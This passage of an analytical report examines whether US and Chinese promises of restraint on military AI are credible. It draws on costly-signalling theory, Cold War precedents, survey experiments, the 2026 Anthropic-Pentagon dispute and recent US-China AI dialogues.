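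Sometimes the alarm is justified. Both sides learned from the exercise about the dead pilot that the other would probably not believe an honest explanation, an unwelcome but useful lesson. People who hold the deterrence view may even want some alarm to get through, since a Chinese expert who goes home convinced that American targeting is very good is carrying the message they want sent.

Chinese fears of losing the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack are the hardest to ease in these dialogues. If American sensors and software really are getting better at finding mobile launchers, an honest conversation would confirm the fear. If they are not, an American could reassure Chinese planners only by explaining what the sensors miss, which would be secret information that a former official could not reveal at an unofficial meeting.

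## When a promise of restraint is believable

A retired general can tell Chinese experts at an unofficial meeting that the United States will use military AI with restraint, and a president can say so publicly. A government with aggressive plans would also have strong reason to say this. The promise should therefore change a rival's mind only if an aggressive government would be less likely to make it, usually because that government would have to give up more to keep it.

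### What a promise has to cost

Political scientists use "cheap talk" for statements that anyone can make at no cost. A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would find too costly to imitate. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make themselves believed. They can tie their hands, by committing so publicly that voters or other audiences at home will punish them for backing down. Or they can sink costs, by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops. Mobilising shows a willingness to fight, but to reassure a rival, a state has to give up something an aggressor would want to keep.

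Suppose any state gains 10 points if its rival believes its promise of restraint, because the rival then builds less. A defensive state that really restrains its military AI loses 4 points in efficiency, while an aggressive state loses 14 because it gives up a tool it needs for its plans.

| | Defensive state | Aggressive state |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a bare statement and is believed | 10 | 10 |
| Really holds back and is believed | 6 | −4 |

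Only the defensive state gains from real restraint, so a rival that sees real restraint learns which kind of state it faces. Both kinds would promise restraint, so a rival that understands this ignores a promise alone, and neither state gets its payoff of 10.

An aggressive state can also promise restraint and cheat. Let *p* be the probability that the rival catches it and forces it to comply. If the state still keeps the benefit of having been believed, its expected payoff from cheating is 10 − 14*p*. This is above zero when *p* is below 10/14, or about 0.71, so the state cheats whenever the chance of detection is lower than that. A penalty for cheating lowers the chance of detection that the rival needs to deter it.

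| Extra penalty for a caught cheat | Detection needed to stop an aggressive state pretending |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 26 | 25% |
| 86 | 10% |

A defensive state might also be tempted to cheat. Without a penalty, its expected loss would be 4*p* if it cheated and 4 if it complied, so it would do slightly better by cheating. When *p* is 0.8, a penalty of 1 is enough to remove the temptation.

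All these numbers are invented. A real signal does not have to separate restrained states from aggressive ones perfectly. For example, if an observer starts with a trust of 0.5 and thinks half of aggressive states would falsely promise restraint, a promise raises its trust to 0.67, about the level needed for restraint in the earlier trust game.

### How large the first step should be

Kydd (2000) showed that reassurance can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. His model has two rounds, so that states can test each other on a smaller issue before they face the main one. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version with simple payoffs. In the main round, a defensive state gets 2 if both hold back, 1 if it arms while the other holds back, 0 if both arm, and −1 if it holds back alone. An aggressive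 state gets 2 if it arms while the other holds back and 1 if both hold back, with the other payoffs unchanged. The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by α, which measures how much is at stake.

An aggressive state may hold back in the first round to exploit its rival in the second. Holding back lowers its payoff by α whatever the rival does, but it gains 2 in the second round if the rival is defensive and is deceived. It expects this with probability *t*, its starting trust. Pretending is therefore worthwhile unless α is at least 2*t*.

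A defensive state gains α from holding back in the first round if the other state is defensive too, and loses α if the other is aggressive. It also expects 2*t* from cooperating later. If *t* is below one half, it will hold back only when α is no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). Holding back works as a signal when α lies between the two limits.

| Starting trust | Smallest first step that deters pretence | Largest first step a defensive state will risk |
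|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Some range of sizes for the first step always works, which is why Kydd thought that two defensive states could build trust however suspicious they were at first. But the range becomes very narrow as trust falls. Critics call this a Goldilocks problem, because the step must be large enough to prove something without being too dangerous to take. At a trust of 0.05, the first step must be 10 to 11 percent as important as the main issue. No government can measure the importance of a limit on targeting software that precisely.

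### Four kinds of costly signal

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek extended Fearon's two mechanisms to four by distinguishing whether the state bears the cost now or later, and whether that cost depends on its later actions. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the scheme to AI in a 2023 report for CSET. The table adapts some of their examples to military use.

| Kind | When the state pays | Example in military AI |
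|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public policy on human judgement over the use of force |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | A large centre for testing military AI |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Years of outside checks on chips and software |
| Reducible costs | Now, with some of the money back if it keeps its word | Targeting software designed to explain its recommendations |

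Sunk costs are less useful for reassurance than they seem, because a cost that is the same for both kinds of state doesn't show which kind is paying it. In the example, both would pay for a testing centre that costs 6, and neither would pay for one that costs 12. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that an aggressive state may even have more to gain from being believed. If being believed were worth 15 to it, only the aggressive state would pay 12, and a rival that took the spending as a sign of restraint would trust the wrong state.

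Patell and Guest write about future AI powerful enough to let the United States threaten the survival of other countries, where the reward for deceiving a rival would be enormous. The reward is smaller with software like the Maven Smart System, but a signal that costs honest and deceptive states the same amount is no more informative. Installment costs, which a state pays over time, have the same weakness unless the money buys something that also makes cheating easier to detect, as regular inspections would.

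Reducible costs are more promising. Software that explains its recommendations takes longer to build, but a military that leaves decisions to its officers recovers some of the cost through fewer mistakes. A military that plans to remove the officers recovers much less. Patell and Guest also suggest escrow, in which a state hands over assets and loses them if it breaks its promise. In the earlier example, a deposit of 26 would work like a penalty of 26, but the rival would still have to catch a quarter of cheats.

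The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons shows how little a public policy can bind a government. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) cancelled a version from 2012, and President Trump later gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it again, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*. Patell and Guest call this general difficulty the type shift problem. A promise may describe today's leaders accurately but reveal little about their successors. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit.

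Foreign governments may also misunderstand what the policy promises. Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and foreign leaders often cite a requirement for a "human in the loop" that the directive does not contain. The directive also does not cover decision-support systems such as Maven, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*. A Chinese analyst who heard the officials and then read the directive could easily mistake their carelessness for deceit.

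### Why software is hard to check

Tied hands and deposits both depend on catching cheating, so the value of a promise about military AI depends heavily on *p*, the chance of detection. Detection is difficult partly because, as Colin Kahl has remarked, an outsider can hardly tell a drone with AI from one without it.

An inspector who examines a targeting program may learn nothing about what it does the next day, because its operators can load a different version. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, but Patell and Guest note that anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo that training. A government would have to prove both that its model was safe when the inspector saw it and that nobody had altered it since.

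The government would also have to prove that it had no undeclared systems. For the most powerful models, Patell and Guest suggest tracking large amounts of computing power, which might reveal a secret data centre. Tracking would not reveal much military software, because some of it can be trained on few chips. The Chinese company Chang Guang, for example, trained its satellite-image model on 16. Beijing would probably want American commercial models covered too. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military authors treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as an extension of American state power.

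Inspections thorough enough to expose cheating would also show a rival what the software can detect and what it misses, and the rival could use that knowledge to hide its forces. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* lists the tension between transparency and security among the drawbacks of signalling. The tension is particularly severe for targeting software, unlike missiles, which an inspector can count without learning how to defeat them.

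With a decision-support system, much of the restraint lies in how people use it. A state could describe its software accurately and promise that a person would approve every strike, but then give that person only ten seconds to decide.

Suppose a military has 20 headquarters and secretly uses forbidden software in one of them. Inspectors visit four each year, chosen at random, and recognise the software half the time when they visit the right one. They therefore have a 10 percent chance of catching the violation each year, and it takes 12 years for their cumulative chance to reach about 72 percent.

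Better records could make a promise of restraint more believable. A headquarters could log every AI recommendation, who approved it and how long the officer spent on it, then give its rival a short code computed from each day's log. The code would reveal practically nothing about the log's contents, but investigators who opened the log after a disputed strike could recompute the code, and it would not match if anyone had since altered the log. Officers could still enter false records from the start, though outsiders could make this harder by comparing the number of strikes in the logs with the damage visible in satellite images.

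Patell and Guest also discuss chips that would enforce limits on the software they run, but report that these may take several years to develop. Governments could instead promise restraint in something that outsiders can already see. CNAS (2022) notes that arms control can apply at any stage from research to the use of a weapon, and use is usually the most visible. For example, a rival could easily check a promise never to attack nuclear launchers with conventional weapons, but would discover a breach only when the missiles were on their way, too late for a country worried about a first strike.

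Leaks also raise *p*, more for the United States than for China. American journalists, members of Congress and a lawsuit over pollution have exposed details of how the Pentagon used AI in Iran. Outsiders have far fewer ways to find out what the PLA is doing. An American promise should therefore be more believable than the same promise from China, although Chinese officials who think Washington controls its press and companies may disagree.

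### Nuclear tests, short-range warheads and satellites

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him. He extended the pause several times. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in the meantime, and the Soviet Union began testing again in February 1987.

The Reagan administration's reasons for refusing partly fit the theory. The Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests, so American officials said it gave up little by pausing. They doubted that seismometers could reliably detect small explosions. They also remembered 1961, when Moscow ended an earlier pause with a series of large tests it must have prepared in advance. But the administration would probably have refused even if it had fully believed Gorbachev, because it wanted to keep testing new warheads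 and technology for missile defence.

The signal grew stronger with time because each extension of the moratorium on nuclear tests set the Soviet weapons programme back further. In July 1986, scientists working with an American environmental group set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. This made secret tests harder. A month later the House of Representatives voted to restrict American tests, but the measure did not become law. Gorbachev seems to have persuaded some Americans, but not those who decided whether the United States would stop testing.

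Gorbachev had more success with other acts. In December 1986 he released the famous dissident Sakharov from internal exile, which impressed some of his strongest critics in Washington. The West could do little to exploit the release militarily, so he could make a large gesture without the risks of a large arms cut. A year later he signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, with inspectors watching. Kydd applied his theory to Gorbachev's efforts, and *Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg 1999) treats growing trust as central to how the Cold War ended.

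The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 went much faster and involved no treaty or inspections. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships, and take its bombers off alert. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992.

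The promises succeeded because both governments already wanted the result, even though the worked example suggests that promises so hard to check should have done little to convince either side. A failed coup in Moscow that August had made both governments fear that the Soviet leadership would lose control of warheads scattered across republics that were about to become independent. Many of the weapons had also lost their purpose as Soviet forces left eastern Europe. Both sides gave up little by showing restraint, and the announcements helped them act at about the same time. The lack of inspections mattered more when relations worsened. American officials later complained that Russia had not finished its cuts, Russia said it had practically done so, and neither could prove its case.

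The third promise was easy to check, but rivals did not copy it. On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct tests in which a missile destroys a satellite. Russia had conducted such a test five months earlier, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. Any country with good radar can detect these tests, so *p* is close to 1.

Dozens of countries made the same pledge, but most were American allies or partners that had never had an anti-satellite missile. In December 2022, 155 countries voted for a UN resolution supporting the pledge. China and Russia voted against it, and India, the only other country to have destroyed a satellite with a missile, abstained. China and Russia wanted a treaty on weapons in space instead, and objected that the pledge left the United States free to keep its missiles and develop other ways of attacking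 satellites.

Chinese and Russian officials may well have believed that the United States would keep its promise, but they could have done so without learning anything about American aims. The United States had already shown that it could destroy a satellite and had little need to do so again, so an aggressive American government would have given up little more by making the promise than a defensive one.

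This is a risk for promises about military AI too. The limits that are easiest to accept and check, such as keeping AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself, may be ones that even an aggressive state would observe for its own safety. They can still prevent accidents. A limit on AI that finds targets would reveal more about a state's aims, but the state would give up more by accepting it, and it would be much harder to check.

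### Experiments on costly signals

The theory assumes that observers understand what a sender stands to lose by signaling and change their minds accordingly. Yoder and Haynes tested this with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played Kydd's two-round game for money at Purdue University. The experimenters randomly assigned each player to be defensive or aggressive, told players the chance that their partner was defensive, and varied the stakes of the first round. After that round, players guessed their partner's type and said how sure they were.

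The players behaved roughly as Kydd's theory predicts. When the first-round stakes were lowest, defensive players made less than 60 percent of the cooperative moves, so a cooperative move revealed little about whether a player was defensive. That share was nearly 85 percent when the stakes were highest. Pairs of defensive players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

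But players in the laboratory cooperated much less than the theory predicts. When they knew that only a third of partners were defensive, pairs of defensive players failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even with intermediate stakes. Kydd had argued that low initial trust need not prevent reassurance. It was a serious obstacle for these players, even though they knew the rules and payoffs exactly, which no government does.

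Quek tested all four kinds of signal on 1,707 American adults in 2017. They read that Country X had threatened war over territory, and that its threat had cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely X was to carry out the threat.

| Kind of signal | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
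| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds of cost, a low-cost signal was no more convincing than a free one. The exception was reducible costs, where even a small cost made people noticeably more likely to believe the threat. Installment costs had the weakest effect, and the difference between no cost and high cost could easily have been due to chance. If promises of restraint work the same way, a low-cost gesture on military AI would be wasted unless the state could recover its cost by keeping its word. That assumption is quite uncertain, because people may judge threats and reassurances very differently.

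Real leaders also respond to costly signals. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, reports a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament. They found threats more credible when a state had tied its hands or sunk costs. Their judgments of the signals' credibility varied widely, and their general outlook on foreign policy explained this variation better than their military or political experience did.

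Leaders usually have advisers, which may make them less likely to change their minds. Kertzer describes a large experiment in which groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve, or willingness to fight, than individuals did, and then changed it less when they received new information. If groups judge intentions the way they judge resolve, a Politburo or a National Security Council would be slower to notice restraint than any of its members alone.

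*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports the most relevant experiments on reassurance, two survey experiments on how the American public reacted to the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. The people who changed their minds most in response to costly signals were those who needed reassurance least. People who were already suspicious tended to dismiss the signals, so the same evidence pushed opinions further apart.

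None of these experiments involved military AI. A direct test could show Chinese and American officers the same limit on targeting software, while varying how much a state gave up by adopting it and how easily a rival could check it. CSET recommended something similar when it proposed adding costly signals to tabletop exercises.

### Observers who explain restraint away

These results support an old objection to the theory, that a hostile observer can always explain restraint in a way that discredits it. If the United States limited its use of AI, a suspicious Chinese official could say that the software did not work, that the limit was for show, or that the Americans were waiting for something better. Offensive realists, who think states must always assume the worst of each other, consider this suspicion prudent because an aggressive state might hold back until it was strong enough to attack.

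Suspicious Americans reason similarly about China. Scobell and He (2026) criticise American analysts who infer China's most ambitious aims from what it could do. Such an analyst would give little weight to a Chinese promise that left the PLA's forces intact, and might see even a real reduction as a temporary retreat.

Kydd's supporters reply that a rational observer, however sceptical, should become at least slightly more trusting after a signal that an aggressive state would be less likely to send than a defensive one. Suppose an official puts the probability that a rival is defensive at 0.5. He thinks a defensive state would always make a certain concession and an aggressive one would make it 90 percent of the time. One concession raises his estimate only to 0.53, and seven raise it to 0.68. If he started at 0.2, he would need about 20 to reach the same level. Each concession must be separate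 evidence, so seven announcements of the same policy would not count as seven concessions. If the official thinks an aggressive state would always make the concession too, no number of them will change his estimate.

A rival will find it hard to dismiss a limit on military software as a cover for failure if the software visibly works, or as a temporary pause if the limit would take years to reverse. The rival is also more likely to trust its own satellites or inspectors than an American report. These measures are more burdensome than a speech, and a government that fears its rival may reasonably refuse them. Patell and Guest think reassurance becomes more practical when the rival is unsure of American capabilities and intentions, because there is then less fear to overcome.

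A signal also does not need to convince everyone. Caspar Weinberger never accepted that Gorbachev had changed, but Reagan did, and as president he could act on it. Reagan's equivalent in Beijing would be someone undecided with real influence over military policy, and foreigners know little about who that might be.

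## How promises of restraint on military AI have been received

The United States and China have made public promises about military AI for more than a decade. Most did not require the country making them to give up anything it was using or clearly wanted, so a suspicious rival could easily dismiss them. One promise, on nuclear weapons, led China to publicly adopt a position that Washington had urged on it, but none has visibly changed what either country plans to build.

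### American rules that China did not copy

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, when no other country had a detailed public policy on autonomous weapons. Under the 2023 version, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the required senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The Pentagon does not publish the reviews, so a foreign government cannot tell whether they have ever blocked a weapon's approval. The directive requires some extra time and paperwork from the US military, which an American government with aggressive plans could easily accept.

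China did not respond with a comparable rule. At UN talks in April 2018, its delegation said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. China defined these weapons narrowly, excluding any that an operator could call off, so the ban would have covered few weapons that a military was likely to buy.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department launched in February 2023, applies to decision-support systems such as Maven as well as to weapons. It is not legally binding, but governments that endorse it agree to test their systems, to keep the ability to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways, and to train people against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestions too readily. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024,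 but China and Russia had not.

The Iran war was the first large test of the American promise on automation bias, and a foreign observer would naturally look at the strike on the school in Minab. Officials told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. If so, the United States fell short of a standard it had asked other states to adopt. Publishing even a redacted version of its inquiry's findings would have helped the Pentagon's case if the officials are wrong.

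### China's calls for human control

In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN conference on conventional weapons. It urged countries, especially the major powers, to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage. Lonergan quotes its warning that military AI could lead to "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and damage strategic stability.

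The paper named no weapon that China would forgo. In February 2026, Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry's arms control department told an international summit that China would advance "military intelligentization" according to its security needs, while staying out of any AI arms race and keeping its policy transparent. The newsletter Geopolitechs published a translation in *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

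In terms of the arms-race model, Li promised that China would not build arms in response to its rivals' arms, but left it free to build as much as it liked for its own reasons. Outsiders can hardly tell these two motives apart, so they would almost never be able to see that China had broken the promise.

American participants in the unofficial talks responded to such statements mainly by asking for more detail. An American analyst could fully believe the 2021 paper and still worry about the PLA's request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, because the paper does not rule out such a system.

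The paper also helps to date Chinese criticism of the United States. When the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin objected in March 2026 to the pursuit of "absolute military dominance", his phrase closely resembled one that Chinese diplomats had used in 2021 and Li had used weeks before the Iran war. His words are therefore poor evidence that the war changed anyone's mind.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear decisions

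In 2022, the United States committed to keeping a person involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and it later urged China to do the same. According to the American account, which Lonergan quotes, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Peru in November 2024.

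Biden and Xi's agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons is the clearest case of a rival changing its stated position after a promise of restraint. China had not previously made this commitment jointly with the United States, and it included the commitment in its own account of the meeting. But the change does not show that China had come to trust American intentions. Xi had good reasons not to let software launch China's missiles, whatever he thought of Biden. An aggressive state would have the same reasons, so neither side learned much about the other's aims.

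The wording also left out the problem that most worries Chinese nuclear researchers, that American AI could locate China's mobile missiles. The 2022 American commitment covered actions that *inform* a decision, but the joint statement covered only the decision itself. Both countries could comply with it while using AI to find missile launchers or assess warnings of an attack, so it gave Chinese planners no reason to worry less about their missiles being found.

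Neither country showed much interest in extending the principle through the UN. In 2025, every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a General Assembly resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). This is consistent with the 2024 statement, since a government can keep people in charge of its own missiles and still refuse to let others set conditions, but it suggests that both countries valued the commitment partly because it was so limited.

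### Both powers decline at A Coruña

On 4 and 5 February 2026, 85 countries attended the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain. The Netherlands and South Korea had started the series, and each summit ended with a non-binding document that governments could endorse.

| Summit | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
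| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 at the close, 40 by late February | No | No |

The 2026 document contained 20 principles, such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Tension between the United States and Europe made others hesitate. RSIS adds that the document left out an expert commission's recommendation for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, so the United States and China were not rejecting such an agreement when they opted out.

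Signing a promise that is easy to break reveals little about a state, because an aggressive government could have signed the document and ignored it, as could one that only wanted to look responsible. But a refusal to sign can be informative. Washington refused, so it evidently thought that signing even a non-binding text had some drawback, or that refusing had some benefit. It had signed both earlier documents under a different president, which shows how quickly a new government can drop its predecessor's commitments.

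Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, explained the refusals in an article that Geopolitechs summarises. He thought the United States wanted to protect its lead, avoid transparency and keep room for "gray-zone" operations, meaning hostile acts short of war. He thought China had declined because the principles were vague and the rules could lock in Western dominance. He also acknowledged that China was catching up quickly and needed freedom to develop its own systems, a motive much like the one he criticised in the United States.

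This is a small example of the habit Jervis described of blaming a rival's motives rather than its situation. But Jin is a journalist, so his article does not establish what China's leaders thought. He did point out that nobody could verify compliance and that the technology was changing faster than the rules, which were obstacles for both countries. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, similarly told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because each wanted restrictions but feared limiting itself while its adversaries moved ahead.

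The Iran war began three weeks later, so neither refusal was a response to it.

### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's penalty

The costliest restraint of the period came from a company, Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Its model Claude was already running on classified networks. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on the military using Claude for mass surveillance of people in the United States or to power fully autonomous weapons.

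Those limits conflicted with Hegseth's January order that contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February 2026, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the evening of the 27th to accept that language. Officials warned that if the company refused, the Pentagon might declare it a supply-chain risk or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

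Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected that current models were not reliable enough for them. He said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon improve the models. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

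Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either of the uses that Anthropic wanted to rule out. The department objected to letting any company dictate how it made operational decisions, so by its own account the dispute was over who should set the limits.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant mainly for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Claude was still part of Maven when the bombing of Iran began the next day.

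Hegseth had announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, but the company said the formal letter it received on 4 March covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law, so the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its contracts. Later that month, Amodei met the White House chief of staff, and both sides called the meeting productive. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, but Anthropic was not among them.

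Anthropic accepted the loss of a large customer and a fight with its own government to keep its limits on the use of Claude. A company that was only posing would have been much less likely to do this, so a foreign observer has good reason to think Anthropic was sincere. But Anthropic does not command any forces, and its limits would not have changed the Iran campaign, because officers used Claude to help find targets and a person approved the strikes. The surveillance limit protected people in the United States, so it offered nothing to anyone in China.

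Anthropic was not showing goodwill towards Beijing either. It had stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies in 2025 and had campaigned for tighter controls on chip exports, so a Chinese official could admire its caution about unreliable weapons and still consider it hostile.

An observer can draw less certain conclusions about the American government. One interpretation is that Washington wants fully autonomous weapons soon and was removing an obstacle. Another is that it would have punished any supplier that claimed a veto, whatever the subject. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced on the evening of 27 February, supports the second interpretation, because it shows that the Pentagon would accept limits if they followed its own rules rather than the supplier's. OpenAI said its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons where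 law or policy required human control. The contract cited the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 as the policy on weapons.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a government planning to field such weapons would certainly have punished Anthropic, while one without such plans would have had a 60 percent chance of doing so because it disliked the veto. An observer who started at even odds would, after seeing the penalty, think it 62.5 percent likely that the government had such plans. The penalty would then be a reason for more suspicion, but far from proof.

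Chinese officials took the suspicious view, at least in public, when two ministries criticised Washington's demands on AI companies in early March. Later that month, the case showed that an American company could refuse the Pentagon and win an injunction, which no Chinese company could expect to do against the PLA. But the ruling protected Anthropic from retaliation without requiring the Pentagon to accept the company's limits, so it gave China little reassurance about American weapons.

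### What the leaders agreed in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments agreed to start official talks on AI. Fudan University credited the visit with moving AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. DigiChina, a forum run from Stanford University, published *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, in which one contributor saw incremental progress in a longer effort to calm relations. The United States had eased some controls on AI chips, and China had suspended controls on rare earths until November. Both governments gave up something of value, but these concessions concerned trade rather than military AI.

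Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former US officials valued the talks for insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, a reason that has little to do with restraint. An aggressive government would want that information too, so a state's agreement to talk is weak evidence of its aims.

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade negotiations in New York, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the delegations. Lonergan reports that the Americans proposed a way for each side to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced the results on 25 and 26 September.

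| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026, Washington | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange *by* November, and a channel for incidents | An AI dialogue, with the next exchange *in* November, and a channel for incidents. Xi also said AI must stay under human control |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | People must be involved in military decisions that use AI | AI must always remain under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

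*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two September texts, which are nearly identical except in what they call the technology. The American text says "super intelligence" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has told his government to replace it. Most specialists use "super intelligence" only for future systems far more capable than people. A later American government could therefore argue that the agreement never covered ordinary military software, and China could reasonably feel cheated.

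On 28 September, China publicly called its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, The Express Tribune reported in *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

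It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. On 10 November, Bessent said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks were still due and that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November, and the governments met their deadline if that discussion counts as the exchange. There is no public account of a separate session between the delegations that month.

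The next day, Bessent gave two versions of a promise, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

Under the broader promise, a person would take part in each of the more than 13,000 American strikes on Iran, while under the narrower one, a president could order the campaign and leave every later strike to software. American officials say that people approved the strikes in Iran, so the United States could have kept either promise without fighting the war differently, and the strike on the Minab school would probably have complied with both.

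China has not publicly confirmed either version. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reproduces the Chinese state news agency's report, in which Xi asks both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent said but much vaguer. If the PLA later used an autonomous weapon, Americans might accuse China of breaking a promise Beijing had never published. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that as of the end of November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

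The rivalry continued the same week. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. On the 19th, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said that human control had nothing to do with competition. If he is right, a promise of human control reveals little about how hard either side intends to compete.

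### Confidence-building rather than arms control

Erica Lonergan argues that the September agreements should be judged as confidence-building measures, not as arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, to lower the risk that an accident or misunderstanding escalates. The dialogue and the incident channel do not restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

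Cold War precedents include the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and their 1972 agreement on rules to prevent incidents between their ships and aircraft at sea. Neither measure required the two governments to trust each other's aims, and neither ended the arms race.

Lonergan thinks the United States and China now face a similar trade-off. Each wants the military advantages of AI but fears what could happen if AI influences decisions about nuclear weapons. She adds that China also worries that AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule, so the two governments may have different incidents in mind when they talk about security. If she is right, states that expect to remain rivals would still want the channel, so its existence is little evidence of restraint.

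Using the channel could be better evidence. In the earlier example, an incident that looked like an attack lowered the observer's trust from 0.70 to about 0.19. Suppose a defensive state whose software had malfunctioned would send a warning before the victim noticed 60 percent of the time, while a real attacker would do so only 5 percent of the time, since a warning helps the victim defend itself. A warning would then raise the observer's trust to about 0.74. If no warning came, trust would fall to 0.09, below the 0.19 expected if there were no channel.

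The figures are invented, but they illustrate a real risk. Once a channel exists, silence looks worse, even though a government may be silent only because it has not yet discovered the fault. An apology sent after the victim has complained is much less convincing, because an attacker would send one too.

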